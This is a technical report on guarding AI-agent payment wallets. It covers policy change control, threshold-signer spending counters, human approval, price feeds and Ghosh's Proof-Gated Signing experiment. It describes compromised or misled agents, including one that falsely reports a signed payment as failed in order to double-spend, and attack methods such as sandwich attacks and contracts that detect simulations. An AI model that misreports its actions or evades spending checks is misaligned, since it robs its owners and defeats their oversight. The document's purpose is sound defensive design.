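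Fireblocks' *x402 Protocol Reference* lists the errors that a facilitator returns when the signed amount or recipient differs from the seller's terms. This check protects the seller, but a payment to an attacker will pass it if the attacker supplied the terms. The signers should therefore compare the fields they sign with the company's policy, not with those terms.

The signers must also identify the blockchain and token before they compare amounts. A sample reply in x402's *Payment Schemes* lists two options on different blockchains, each for 1,000 units. One option is in USDC, where 1,000 units is worth a tenth of a cent, but the other is in a token whose units have a different value.

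The protocol has three payment schemes, and the amount at risk differs between them.

| Scheme | What a signature authorizes | What to count against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| exact | A fixed payment | The full payment |
| upto | Any charge up to a maximum | The maximum |
| batch-settlement | A running total to be taken from an earlier deposit | The deposit |

x402's *Exact* explains that the first scheme uses ERC-3009 by default where the token supports it, as USDC does. Rule 3 is enough for these payments. The alternative is Permit2, which may first need a token approval, and rule 1 would deny it.

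The "upto" scheme suits services whose price depends on use. In an example from Base, the buyer authorizes up to $0.10 and the seller charges $0.04. The signers have to count the full $0.10 against the spending limit when they sign, since the seller could charge that much.

In batch settlement, the agent deposits money in an escrow contract and then signs a voucher for each request. In x402, each voucher is for the total owed so far, not just the latest request. If the agent buys 25 files at 2 USDC each, the first voucher is for 2 USDC, the second for 4 and the last for 50. A policy that added up the vouchers would count 650 USDC, even though the agent spent only 50. A limit of 50 USDC per voucher would block the 26th purchase, which costs only 2 USDC, because its voucher is for 52. Counting the deposit as the amount spent avoids both errors, because the seller can't take more than the escrow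 holds. The example policy permits only the "exact" scheme, which is enough for an agent that makes a few purchases an hour.

### Who can change the policy

Anyone who can raise the limit or add a recipient can get the signers to approve a theft. Every signer would apply the new policy correctly, so the threshold would not stop the theft. Policy changes therefore need stronger protection than any payment does.

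A separate group of people should approve policy changes. The company could appoint three administrators and require two of them to sign each new version. Each signer should store the administrators' public keys and verify their signatures itself. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the service that distributes policies could rewrite the rules for every signer at once. AESP's signing software, for example, accepts a policy only if the owner has signed a certificate containing the policy's hash.

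Privy, a wallet infrastructure company, distinguishes between owners, who can change policies, and signers, who can only act within them. According to Privy's *Update a policy*, changes require the owner's signature if the policy has an owner, so every policy should have one. Privy also recommends editing individual rules instead of replacing the whole policy. If two administrators each replace it at about the same time, the second version could restore a seller that the first had removed.

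Dakota requires signatures from a designated group to change an existing policy, but anyone with the company's API key can create a new one. Since an extra policy can override the default denial, a reviewer should find out who can attach one to the wallet.

Changes that tighten the policy should take effect at once, whereas changes that loosen it should wait. The table gives one workable arrangement.

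| Change | Approval | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the wallet, remove one of several sellers or lower a limit | Any one administrator | Immediately |
| Unfreeze the wallet, add a seller, raise a limit or permit a new function | Two of three administrators | After 24 hours, unless any administrator cancels |
| Export the key, restore a key share, or change the signers, the threshold or the administrators | Two of three administrators | After 24 hours, unless any administrator cancels |

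The delay gives the third administrator time to notice a change that the other two didn't actually make. It also prevents the agent from paying a new seller until the next day. An attacker with one administrator's credentials could freeze the wallet, but this is much less harmful than emptying it. In a 3-of-5 group, a tighter policy takes effect once three honest signers have it.

AESP requires extra confirmation for eight kinds of change that loosen a policy. It requires a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget, widen the agent's general powers or clear the allowlist. It requires only ordinary confirmation to add one address, remove a time restriction, lower the minimum balance, turn off first-payment review or extend the policy's expiry. This ranking seems wrong for the market-data wallet, where one new address could be enough for a thief to collect the balance in payments of 50 USDC.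 The list also omits adding a permitted function, such as "approve". It would be safer to treat every change as loosening unless the software can show that the new policy allows nothing the old one denied. That test must account for engine defaults under which deleting a policy or emptying an allowlist removes a limit.

Freezing the wallet does not cancel anything the signers have already signed. Wang notes that earlier token approvals and released transactions remain valid. An unused x402 authorization also remains valid, but only until the five-minute expiry in rule 3.

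### Key export and recovery

Anyone who exports the private key can sign transactions without going through the policy, so key export needs at least as much protection as removing every limit. Silence Laboratories' engine can apply rules to key export, share refresh and changes to the threshold. The engine cannot read the time, so a separate service would have to enforce the 24-hour delay. Privy's enclave checks both key exports and signatures against the policy.

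AESP's signing software has no function for exporting the private key. This is the best choice for most agent wallets, because a company that wants to change provider can create a new key and move the money to it. The company still needs a way to move the money out if the operator refuses to sign.

Recovery needs the same care because restored key shares can also be used to sign without a policy check. The 24-hour delay causes little disruption as long as the remaining signers can still make payments. Losing a mandatory signer freezes the wallet, so the company may want a backup machine that already runs the same policy check.

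By default, Turnkey lets users, including the agent, change their own credentials. An intruder who controls the agent might use this to keep access after the company revokes the original credential, so the policy should explicitly deny the agent permission to change its own credentials.

### When a person should decide

The policy engine can ask a person to decide on payments that are too unusual to allow automatically but too useful to deny. As Cobo's *Policy engine* describes, the engine holds the request, notifies the owner and gives the agent a reference number it can use to check for a decision. If the owner approves, the payment proceeds.

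The market-data company could allow payments up to 50 USDC, ask a manager to approve payments between 50 and 200, and deny anything larger. The agent's usual 2 USDC purchases would never need the manager's approval. The company should also deny payments to unknown addresses without asking the manager, because adding a seller is a policy change.

A person who gets too many requests may stop reading them. Wang gives 50 requests in 30 minutes as an example and acknowledges that AESP doesn't yet limit the rate. AESP is especially prone to this problem because it sends the owner every request that fails a check. An engine that denies most forbidden requests outright leaves the manager with fewer decisions. Requests should also expire, as they do in AESP after 30 minutes by default, and an expired request should count as a refusal.

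The approval must name the exact transaction. If the manager approves "a payment to the price-data seller", the agent could later change the amount or use the approval twice. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. The software hashes the full payment, including the recipient, amount, token, blockchain, fee and nonce, and the person approves that hash. The approval produces a single-use credential that expires soon. Before signing, the wallet recomputes the hash and refuses to sign if anything has changed. The paper comes from a company that sells such controls, and some of the design is still a proposal, but the logic is sound. In a threshold wallet, each signer should itself verify the manager's signature on the hash, because an intruder in the policy engine could fake a message saying that the payment was approved.

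Approving an exact transaction is difficult when a wallet makes frequent payments. Suppose a 120 USDC payment has account nonce 42 and the manager takes 20 minutes to decide. If the agent makes another payment with nonce 42 in the meantime, the approved transaction can no longer execute. If the wallet reserves nonce 42 and gives the new payment nonce 43, the new payment has to wait for the manager. An ERC-3009 authorization avoids this problem because its random nonce doesn't depend on other payments. Its expiry must be later than the manager's deadline, so the five-minute limit in rule 3 would be too short for payments that need approval.

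The approval must also come through a channel the agent cannot use. Circle emails a one-time code to anyone logging in to an agent wallet, and a second code to confirm a policy change. Circle warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to that email account, because anyone who can read the codes can log in and change the spending policies. This is an easy mistake to make, since many people want an agent to handle their email. The owner should use a separate email account for the wallet and enter the codes personally.

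Another weakness of an emailed code is that it shows only that someone could read the inbox. A signature made on the manager's phone or hardware device can cover the hash of a specific payment. In AESP, the owner's device signs every review decision and policy change, and the agent can only request them. If an attacker controls that device, none of AESP's protections hold, so a company should require approvals from two people on separate devices for its largest payments.

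## Keeping daily and monthly limits across several signers

The example policy caps each payment at 50 USDC but does not limit the number of payments. A misled agent that paid a listed seller 50 USDC every minute would spend 72,000 USDC in a day without breaking a rule. A daily limit of, say, 1,000 USDC would stop it after 20 payments.

### Why a daily limit needs memory

A signer can apply a per-payment cap by reading the request. A daily limit also depends on what the wallet has already spent that day, so the signer needs a counter that stores the running total.

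Some policy engines don't keep track of past payments. Silence Laboratories' engine, for example, can cap single payments but doesn't support daily limits. A budget written into a credential can have the same weakness. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol in which one agent can give another a signed credential with a budget of 50 cents. The program that checks the credential doesn't add up what the second agent spends, because the protocol leaves that to the agent runtime.

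The wallet library that signs an unchecked hash also offers daily and weekly limits. Its policy engine (mpc_wallet_core, *Policy Engine for MPC Agent Wallet*) keeps the totals in memory, so a restart erases them. The engine also skips these limits until it has recorded a first payment. With a daily limit of 10 ether and no per-payment cap, the first payment after a restart could be 100 ether.

A signer should save its spending total to disk before it contributes to a signature. Restoring a backup can bring back an old total, so a restored signer should refuse payments until it has recovered the missing entries from the other signers' records.

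### How separate counters allow overspending

Suppose each signer in a 2-of-3 wallet keeps its own counter with a limit of 1,000 dollars, and counts only the payments it helps to sign. Three payments of 500 dollars can then go through, each signed by a different pair.

| Payment | Signer 1's counter | Signer 2's counter | Signer 3's counter | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars, signed by 1 and 2 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
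| 500 dollars, signed by 2 and 3 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 500 dollars, signed by 1 and 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

No signer has exceeded its limit, but the wallet has paid 1,500 dollars. Even without an attacker, a coordinator that shares the work evenly among the signers will produce this result. If an attacker controls signer 1, the total can reach 2,000 dollars, because signer 1 can ignore its own counter and help signer 2 approve 1,000 dollars and signer 3 approve another 1,000.

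The general formula below is an original derivation. Let c of the n signers be compromised, with c less than t. Every payment needs at least t − c honest signers, and each of them adds the full amount to its counter. If the wallet pays a total of S, the honest signers' counters therefore rise by at least S(t − c) between them. There are n − c honest signers and each stops at L, so the counters can't rise by more than L(n − c). Therefore

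S ≤ L(n − c)/(t − c)

An attacker can reach this maximum by making equal payments and rotating through the honest signers. The table gives the maximum for a limit of $1,000 per signer.

| Group | No compromised signer | One compromised | Two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1,500 | 2,000 | No limit |
| 3-of-3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3-of-4 | 1,333 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 3-of-5 | 1,667 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

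A 3-of-3 wallet never spends more than 1,000 dollars because every honest signer counts every payment. In the other groups, the company has to give the signers a shared total or lower their separate limits.

### One counter or a shared log

A mandatory policy signer can keep the only spending counter, because it takes part in every payment. However, an attacker who takes over this signer also removes the daily limit. The other signers can keep their own counters as a fallback. For example, if each payment also needs any two of three other signers, and each of those three has a daily limit of $1,000, total spending still can't exceed $1,500 a day, because every payment counts toward two of the three limits.

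Alternatively, the signers can share an ordered log that lists each payment before anyone signs it. Each signer adds up the entries and contributes its part of the signature only if the new payment fits within the limit. If the log is a single database, an intruder can delete entries to allow more spending. Several machines can instead maintain the log, using a consensus protocol to agree on the order of entries. Withstanding one malicious machine typically requires at least four machines, and the protocol adds messages to every payment.

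A smart contract can also keep the shared total. VaultLayer's *vincent-send-policy-counter* documents an add-on for wallets built with Lit Protocol's Vincent tools that stores a counter in a contract and updates it before the payment executes. It counts payments rather than dollars, so it could stop the 21st payment of 50 dollars but would count a 2-dollar payment the same as a 50-dollar one.

### Putting payments in order without full consensus

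*FastPay* (Baudet, Danezis and Sonnino, 2020) showed that payments from a single owner's account don't need full consensus. A group of servers tracks account balances, and the payer numbers each payment. Each server approves only one payment per number, and accepts the next number only after receiving proof that enough servers approved the previous payment. The servers never communicate directly, because the payer or recipient carries the approvals between them. Confirmation took less than 100 milliseconds within one continent.

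Wallet signers can number their signing requests in the same way. A signer would approve only one request numbered 42, and would approve request 43 only after seeing the finished signature for request 42. When it saw that signature, it would add the amount of request 42 to its counter, even if other signers had produced the signature.

Numbering requests prevents conflicting approvals if any two groups of t signers have an honest signer in common. In a wallet with n signers, two such groups share at least 2t − n signers, so 2t − n must be greater than c, the number of compromised signers. A 2-of-3 wallet works only if no signer is compromised, since a compromised signer could help approve two different requests with the same number. A 3-of-4 wallet can withstand one compromised signer.

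Ordinary transactions already have a number, the account nonce. If every signer waits for nonce 42 to execute before signing nonce 43, it can read all earlier payments from the ledger. The limit then holds for any c less than t, even in a 2-of-3 wallet. However, the wallet can make only one payment at a time and must wait for each to enter a block or, more safely, for that block to become final. This method doesn't cover x402 authorizations, because they use random nonces.

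Numbering requests can also freeze a wallet. In a 3-of-4 wallet, two signers might approve one request numbered 42 while the other two approve a different one. Neither request can then get three approvals, and no signer will move on to request 43. In *FastPay*, a payer who sends conflicting orders can lose access to the account. *Stingray* (Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias, 2025) reports that a similar conflict on the blockchain Sui can take up to 24 hours to resolve. The coordinator should therefore assign the numbers, so that a misled agent can't cause this conflict by reusing one.

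### Smaller limits for each signer

The signers can also keep separate counters with lower limits. In a t-of-n wallet with up to c compromised signers, limiting each signer to B(t − c)/(n − c) holds total spending to B. For a 2-of-3 wallet and a total of 1,000 dollars, each signer's limit is about 667 dollars if no signer is compromised and 500 dollars if one may be. With limits of 667 dollars, one compromised signer could raise total spending to about 1,333 dollars.

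This method needs no communication between signers, but it can block payments that are within the budget. If one signer goes offline, the other two must sign everything and will stop at 667 dollars. If each signer's limit is 500 dollars, even three working signers can approve only 750 dollars in payments.

Sridhar and colleagues use the same calculation for blockchain validators and add a way to recover the unused budget. In their example, an account holds 9 units, any three of four validators must approve a payment, and one validator may be malicious. Each validator starts with a budget of 6. After spending 6 units, the owner sends the validators proof of those payments. The validators calculate that 3 units remain, and each sets its new budget to 2. Repeating this lets the owner spend nearly everything, and a final ordinary transaction spends the rest. A 3-of-4 wallet could renew its daily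 budget in this way. A 2-of-3 wallet could not do so safely with a compromised signer, for the same reason that numbered requests would fail.

*Fractional Payment Transactions* (Bazzi and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) studies how very small groups of validators can approve small payments in parallel, which it calls the fractional spending problem. It proves that an owner can't spend the whole balance this way and must recover the remainder through a larger group. The protocol's guarantee is only probabilistic, and it needs at least nine validators to withstand one that is compromised. *Secret Quorums* (2024) adds that an attacker who identifies the validators behind a payment can corrupt them before it settles. The method offers little to a wallet with three or five signers, since every threshold signature needs t of them anyway.

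### Choosing a method

A smart-contract account avoids the problem because every payment passes through one contract, which updates its total as the payment executes. The table compares this with the other methods, assuming a daily limit of $1,000 and either a 2-of-3 wallet or a similar wallet with a mandatory policy signer.

| Method | Highest possible total | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy signer with the only counter | 1,000, but no limit if that signer is compromised | Losing the signer freezes the wallet |
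| Shared ordered log | 1,000 if the log is correct | Every payment depends on the log |
| Ordering by account nonce | 1,000 for ordinary transactions | One payment at a time |
| Separate limits of 667 | About 1,000, or 1,333 with one compromised signer | Only 667 available when one signer is offline |
| Separate limits of 500 | 750, or 1,000 with one compromised signer | Only 500 available when one signer is offline |
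| Smart-contract account | 1,000 | Higher fees and a separate counter on each blockchain |

For a company that already has a mandatory policy signer, the best choice seems to be to keep the main counter on that signer and fallback counters on the others. This gives an exact limit in normal use and still restricts the loss if the policy signer fails. In a small 2-of-3 wallet, each signer can keep its own 500-dollar limit, provided that the wallet's usual spending is well below that.

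### Reserving the amount before signing

A single counter can still fail when several requests arrive together. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested three agents that shared a budget of 60 units and paid 23 units for each call to a language model. The software checked the budget before each call but recorded the cost afterwards, so all three calls passed the check and the agents spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials. Khan then made the software reserve an estimated 31 units before each call and used a lock to process reservations one at a time. With this change, the agents stayed within the budget in all 30 trials. The trials were almost identical, so they don't show how often the fault would occur in practice.

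With the fix, only one agent could make its call, because two reservations of 31 exceed the 60 available. The two calls together would have cost only 46. An accurate estimate reduces this waste, and a signer usually has the exact amount of a payment.

Wang's AESP checks the budget and reserves the amount without processing another request in between. mpc_wallet_core has separate functions for checking a payment and recording it, so a program that calls one after the other can make the same error as Khan's unlocked version.

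AESP turns the reservation into a debit when the signing software returns a signature. It releases the reservation only if signing does not complete. A signed payment must count against the limit even if nobody has sent it to the network. Otherwise, an agent could get a signature for 1,000 dollars, report that the payment had failed, get another signature for 1,000 dollars, and then broadcast both payments.

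Other designs for agent budgets follow similar rules:

- *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a payment ledger that records each payment's limit before issuing the payment instruction and never removes or lowers an entry. A retry reuses the original identifier, so it doesn't count twice.
- *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that releases a reservation if it can confirm that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum.
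- In the system described in *TrustBound* (2026), an agent that has claimed 300 dollars of a 500-dollar travel budget keeps that amount reserved even after the company cancels the allowance, because the agent may already have spent it.

The spending ledger in *TrustBound* also rejects negative amounts, which would otherwise increase the remaining budget. It stores amounts as signed 64-bit integers, which are large enough for USDC but can hold only about 9.2 ether when counted in wei, so a signer that tracks ether needs a larger format.

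Releasing a reservation is harder in a threshold wallet than in AESP. After a signer sends its signature share, another signer's refusal doesn't mean the payment has failed, because the coordinator may find a different signer to complete it. The signer should keep the amount reserved until the payment can no longer execute. For an ordinary transaction, that means waiting until a different transaction with the same account nonce is final. For an x402 authorization, it means waiting until the authorization has expired and the final ledger shows that nobody used it.

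A compromised coordinator could abuse this rule by collecting signature shares for payments it never completes, which would fill the signers' counters and block legitimate payments. Short expiry times free the blocked budget sooner.

### Calendar days and rolling windows

If a daily counter resets at midnight, an agent with a daily limit of 1,000 dollars can spend 1,000 at 23:59 and another 1,000 at 00:01 without breaking the limit. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this because the counter still includes the first payment at 00:01, so the agent can't spend again until 23:59.

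| Time | Payment | Calendar-day limit | Rolling 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 23:59 | 1,000 dollars | Allow | Allow |
| Tuesday 00:01 | 1,000 dollars | Allow | Deny |
| Tuesday 23:59 | 1,000 dollars | Deny | Allow |

Cobo's *Spend limits* describes rolling windows of 1 hour, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days. When Cobo denies a payment, its reply includes the time when enough budget will be available, so the agent doesn't need to keep retrying. AESP uses rolling windows for its daily and weekly limits but a calendar month for its monthly limit. With a daily limit of $1,000 and a calendar-month limit of $5,000, an agent could spend $5,000 in the last five days of January and another $5,000 in the first five of February.

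The library mpc-wallet-core resets its daily total at midnight UTC. It also restarts its week numbering each year, so a week that includes New Year's Day can get two budgets. An earlier version of Circle's documentation described rolling limits, but the current version doesn't specify when limits reset, so a company should test the reset time.

To enforce a rolling daily limit exactly, a signer must store the time and amount of each payment from the past 24 hours. It can save space by storing hourly totals instead. It must then add the current hour's total to those of the previous 24 clock hours, because a 24-hour period can touch 25 clock hours. This makes the limit slightly stricter than an exact rolling limit.

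A signer should count a payment against the daily limit from the moment it contributes to its signature until 24 hours after the payment executes. Otherwise, the agent could obtain a signature for 1,000 dollars on Monday and keep it until Wednesday. If the signer removed that amount from its counter on Tuesday, the agent could obtain a signature for another 1,000 dollars on Wednesday and send both payments together.

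The signers also need reliable clocks. An attacker who moves a signer's clock forward by a day can make it stop counting the previous day's payments toward the daily limit. The signer can compare its clock with the time in the latest block and refuse to sign if they differ by more than a few minutes.

Even a rolling daily limit lets the agent spend its remaining daily budget at once, and Wang notes that a burst of requests can do this within seconds. Adding an hourly limit of 100 dollars gives staff more time to notice the problem and still allows 50 purchases an hour at 2 USDC each.

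### Limits in dollars

A limit in USDC needs no price data if the company treats each token as one dollar. If the agent also pays in ether, the signers need an exchange rate to enforce a combined limit. Lit Protocol's *User Owned Guardrails for AI Agents* describes a $100 daily limit that covers all tokens and blockchains. The policy fetches current prices, converts each payment to dollars and adds it to the total.

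The limit then depends on the price source. If the source reports half the true price of ether, the agent can spend twice as much ether. If the source stops working, Cobo skips the dollar limit for that token and lets the payment proceed unless another rule blocks it. An attacker could benefit from blocking the price source or choosing a token that it doesn't cover. Cobo also supports limits in token amounts, and a company should set one for every token the agent can spend. Where possible, it is safer to refuse a payment when the price is missing or old.

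Signers that fetch prices separately may disagree. If one values a payment at 998 dollars and another at 1,003, only the first will approve it under a limit of 1,000. The coordinator can avoid this by sending every signer the same price report, signed by a source the signers trust. Each signer should check the signature and the report's age for itself. Using the higher of two prices from independent sources protects against a price that is too low, but a price that is too high could still block valid payments.

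AESP avoids price data by giving each token on each blockchain its own limit. A payment in a token without a limit fails the policy. Per-token limits are more predictable than a dollar limit, but they don't combine, so an agent with daily limits of 1,000 USDC and 1 ether can spend both amounts on the same day.

### One budget across several blockchains

Limits on separate blockchains also add up, so a wallet that can spend 1,000 dollars a day on each of five blockchains can spend 5,000 a day in total. A contract's counter normally covers only its own blockchain, whereas threshold signers can use one counter for every blockchain on which they sign. Each blockchain has its own sequence of account nonces, so the signers can't use nonces to order payments across blockchains, but they can use common request numbers or a shared log. A simpler option is to divide the budget, for example 600 dollars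 for Base and 400 for Ethereum, but unused money on one can't cover a shortage on the other.

Circle lets a customer set a global limit for all the Ethereum-compatible blockchains it supports and limits for individual blockchains, and it applies the stricter value. Its documentation doesn't make clear whether payments on different blockchains count towards a single total, so a company should test this with small payments before relying on it. The counter must also cover every agent that shares the budget. When an agent delegates work, AESP deducts each sub-agent's spending from both the sub-agent's budget and its parent's.

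### Keeping the running total confidential

A company may not want each signer's operator to know how much it spends. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* suggests splitting the running total into secret shares, so that the group could enforce a cumulative limit without any member learning the total. The paper mentions this as a possible extension, but its security analysis covers only a simpler approval rule.

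Signers can easily update a total that is split into secret shares. If three signers hold 200, 350 and 150 as shares of a 700-dollar total, one of them can record a 50-dollar payment by adding 50 to its share. Checking whether the new total exceeds a 1,000-dollar limit is harder because none of the signers can see the total. They would need an additional cryptographic protocol, which would add computation and messages to every payment.

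The benefit is small for a wallet on a public blockchain, where anyone who knows the address can add up its payments. It could matter more for a company that shares one budget among many addresses or uses a blockchain that hides payment amounts. Even then, the signers would see each payment they check, so an operator that took part in most of them could estimate the total.

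## Checking what a transaction will do when it executes

Decoding a transaction shows a signer which contract it calls and what it sends, but the outcome can also depend on the blockchain's state when the transaction executes. This hardly matters for a plain USDC payment, because the transaction fixes the recipient and the amount. In a trade, however, the agent sends one token to an exchange contract, which calculates at execution how much of another token to return. State drift is a change on the blockchain after a signer checks a transaction but before the transaction executes. Attackers can cause state drift deliberately, so a permitted call to a permitted contract can still lose money.

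### How a permitted call loses money

Many exchange contracts are pools that hold two tokens and set the price from the amounts they hold. Suppose a pool holds 2,500,000 USDC and 1,000 WETH and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Each WETH is worth one ether. Ignoring fees, an agent that pays in 50,000 USDC receives about 19.6 WETH.

As Algithami notes, anyone can see a pending transaction before it enters a block. An attacker who sees the agent's transaction can first buy WETH from the pool with 250,000 USDC, which pushes up the price. The agent's 50,000 USDC then buys only about 16.2 WETH. The attacker sells its WETH at the higher price and makes about 8,700 USDC. Traders call this a sandwich attack, and they call its first step, trading ahead of someone else's pending transaction, front-running.

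The administrator of an upgradeable contract can also replace its code without changing its address, so an allowlisted address may no longer run the code that the company reviewed. Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer, and the token contract's owner may be able to raise that fee from, say, 1% to 90% while a payment is pending.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft of this kind, in which a user lost 143.45 ETH, then worth about $460,895. CyberMaterial's *Crypto Attack Exploits Wallet Simulation* reported the case in January 2025. A phishing site offered the user a "Claim" transaction, and the wallet's preview showed the user receiving a tiny amount of ether. The attackers then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later the user signed, and the transaction emptied the wallet. Running the preview again just before signing would probably have exposed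 this attack, but attackers can also change the contract's state after the user signs.

### Four kinds of check

An allowlist doesn't show what a listed contract will do today.

A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the current blockchain and reports the effects, such as "you will send 10,000 USDC and receive 3.96 WETH". It can expose a fake exchange that keeps most of the money, but it can't predict changes to the blockchain made after it runs. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested ten browser wallets and security tools that simulate transactions and found that front-running could make the preview wrong in all ten.

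Some contracts can also detect a simulation. Two of the ten wallets, MetaMask and Rabby, set the transaction's gas price (its fee rate) to zero when they simulated it. A malicious contract could therefore do nothing harmful when the gas price was zero and steal funds at any other price. *WalletProbe* found 26 contracts deployed in 2024 in which values of this type determined whether the contract moved money or called another contract. After the disclosure, both wallets stopped showing previews for transactions that depend on such values. A signer that simulates transactions should use their real fee settings, and it is safer to refuse a transaction whose result depends on values the signer can't predict.

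A language model can compare a transaction with the agent's task, which neither an allowlist nor a simulation does. For example, it could flag a large trade with no minimum price. However, it can approve a payment to a fake service if the calls look the same as those to a real one.

All three checks happen before signing. A smart-contract account can also apply post-conditions, which are requirements that must hold after the transaction's calls have run. If one fails, the account undoes all the calls.

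| Check | What it examines | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Contracts, functions and recipients | A listed contract whose code, price or fee changes |
| Simulation | Effects on the current blockchain | Later changes, and contracts that detect the simulation |
| Language-model review | Whether the calls suit the task | Fake services whose calls look normal |
| Post-conditions | The outcome at execution | Losses within the permitted range, and assets the conditions omit |

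### Proof-Gated Signing step by step

In Ghosh's Proof-Gated Signing, a program called the guard holds the signing key for a smart-contract account. The agent proposes one or more calls, and the guard takes these steps:

1. It simulates the calls on a copy of the current blockchain.
2. It extracts their effects: changes in the wallet's balances, payments to approved payees, remaining token approvals, and changes in the ownership of contracts the wallet owns.
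3. It refuses the transaction if the effects break a fixed rule. Money may go to ordinary addresses only if they are on the payee list, and each payee has a cap. No untrusted spender may keep a token approval, the wallet must keep its contracts, and tokens without a known price may not move in or out.
4. It has a solver check the limit on losses for every price within a set range.
5. It derives post-conditions from the simulated effects. The wallet may not send more than it did in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99% of what it received there. Other tracked balances may not fall.
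6. It has the solver prove that every outcome allowed by the post-conditions keeps losses within the limit. If the proof fails, the guard raises the 99% to 100% and tries again, and if that also fails it refuses.
7. It signs the calls and the post-conditions together.

The solver is an SMT solver, a program that either finds numbers that meet a set of conditions or proves that none exist. The guard uses it to search for prices at which the loss would be too large. If the solver finds any, the guard refuses the transaction and gives the agent those prices as the reason. Ghosh acknowledges that the solver isn't strictly necessary here, because the worst case always lies at the ends of the price ranges and a program could test those directly. It becomes more useful if the company adds rules that link several assets.

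The loss L is the value that leaves the wallet, minus the value that comes in and any payments to approved payees. V is the value that leaves the wallet apart from those payments. With Ghosh's settings, a transaction must meet two conditions:

L ≤ 0.03·V + 25 dollars

L + earlier losses in the session ≤ 5,000 dollars

The first condition allows for ordinary trading costs. The second is a session budget, which caps the total from many small losses.

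### One swap with numbers

Suppose WETH is worth $2,500 and the agent wants to swap 10,000 USDC for it. In the simulation the wallet receives 3.96 WETH, worth $9,900, so the swap costs 1%.

The guard allows for a 0.5% error in each price. The worst combination for the wallet is USDC at $1.005 and WETH at $2,487.50. At those prices the wallet sends $10,050 and receives $9,850.50, a loss of $199.50. The limit is 3% of $10,050 plus $25, or $326.50, so the swap passes step 4.

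The guard then sets the minimum receipt at 99% of 3.96, which is 3.9204 WETH. If the wallet received only that much, the loss at the worst prices would be $298, which is below $326.50. The proof in step 6 therefore succeeds, and the guard signs the swap with these post-conditions: the USDC balance may fall by at most 10,000, the WETH balance must rise by at least 3.9204, and no other tracked balance may fall.

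If an attacker front-runs the swap so that it would return only 3.5 WETH, the account undoes the swap. The company keeps its 10,000 USDC and loses only the network fee. If the price moves slightly and the swap returns 3.93 WETH, it goes through.

The table applies the same arithmetic to swaps with higher costs.

| WETH received in the simulation | Cost at $2,500 | Worst loss in step 4 | Worst loss with the 99% minimum | Decision |
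|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.96 | 1% | $199.50 | $298.00 | Sign with a minimum of 3.9204 |
| 3.93 | 1.75% | $274.13 | $371.88 | Sign with a minimum of 3.93 |
| 3.90 | 2.5% | $348.75 | – | Refuse |

The guard rejects the last swap even though its $250 cost is below 3%, because the price range adds about 1% to the loss. On large trades, where the extra $25 hardly matters, the effective limit is about 2%. The middle swap will fail if the price moves even slightly in the wrong direction, because its minimum equals the simulated amount. A company that often makes trades costing between 1% and 2% would need a narrower price range or a higher loss limit.

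### The theorem and its assumptions

Let Δ be the actual changes in the wallet's balances and let c be the minimum changes in the post-conditions. For the first swap, c is −10,000 USDC and +3.9204 WETH. The solver proves that both loss conditions hold for every price in the range and every Δ that is at least c. Ghosh's theorem states that if the account then executes the transaction without undoing it, four things are true whatever changed on the blockchain after the check:

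- The wallet's loss meets both conditions at every price in the range.
- Each payee credited with a payment received at least the credited amount.
- Every token approval that the guard checked is within its cap.
- The wallet still owns the contracts that the guard checked.

The account runs the calls and tests the post-conditions in a single transaction, so nobody can change anything between the two. Any transaction that completes must therefore have a Δ of at least c, and the solver has already covered all such cases.

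The theorem assumes that the guard's code is correct, that the agent cannot use the key, and that the account contract applies the post-conditions correctly. It also assumes that the tracked tokens report true balances, that the policy reflects what the owner wants, and that the real prices lie within the range. If the guard's price for WETH is 10% too low, for example, the guard can approve a swap that loses much more than 3%.

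The guarantee doesn't cover signed messages that let someone else move tokens later, or assets that the guard doesn't track, such as NFTs. The fixed rules also have a gap, because the guard caps only the approvals that appeared in the simulation or that it granted earlier in the session. If a contract passes ether on to another address, only the simulation checks that the recipient is on the payee list.

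### The experiment

Ghosh tested the method in 260 scripted scenarios on a private test blockchain, with a wallet that held about $1.85 million. The scenarios included 140 harmful ones, made up of ten variants each of 14 attacks, and 120 honest ones. Since Ghosh designed both the method and the test, the success rates don't predict performance against attacks by other people. But the test judged harm mainly from the attackers' balances, not from the policy, so the method's success wasn't guaranteed by definition.

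| Check | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios passed | Total lost in the harmful scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and solver, without post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full method | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The allowlist blocked more attacks than the simulation because most of the attacks used unfamiliar contracts or recipients. It also blocked 20 legitimate trades because their pools weren't on the list. The full method blocked three legitimate trades, all large swaps that cost between 2.2% and 2.6%.

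In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something after the check. Simulation missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40 and stopped the other ten only because they involved an upgradeable pool that wasn't on the list. With the full method, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50. The account undid 40 of the transactions, and the other ten executed normally.

In those ten, the attacker could read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and tried to front-run it as far as the post-conditions allowed. The 1% tolerance left too little room to profit after paying the pool's 0.3% fee twice. Without the guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. With a deeper pool or a lower fee, an attacker could take up to roughly the full tolerance, or about $100 on a $10,000 swap. A wider tolerance makes trades less likely to fail but lets attackers take more.

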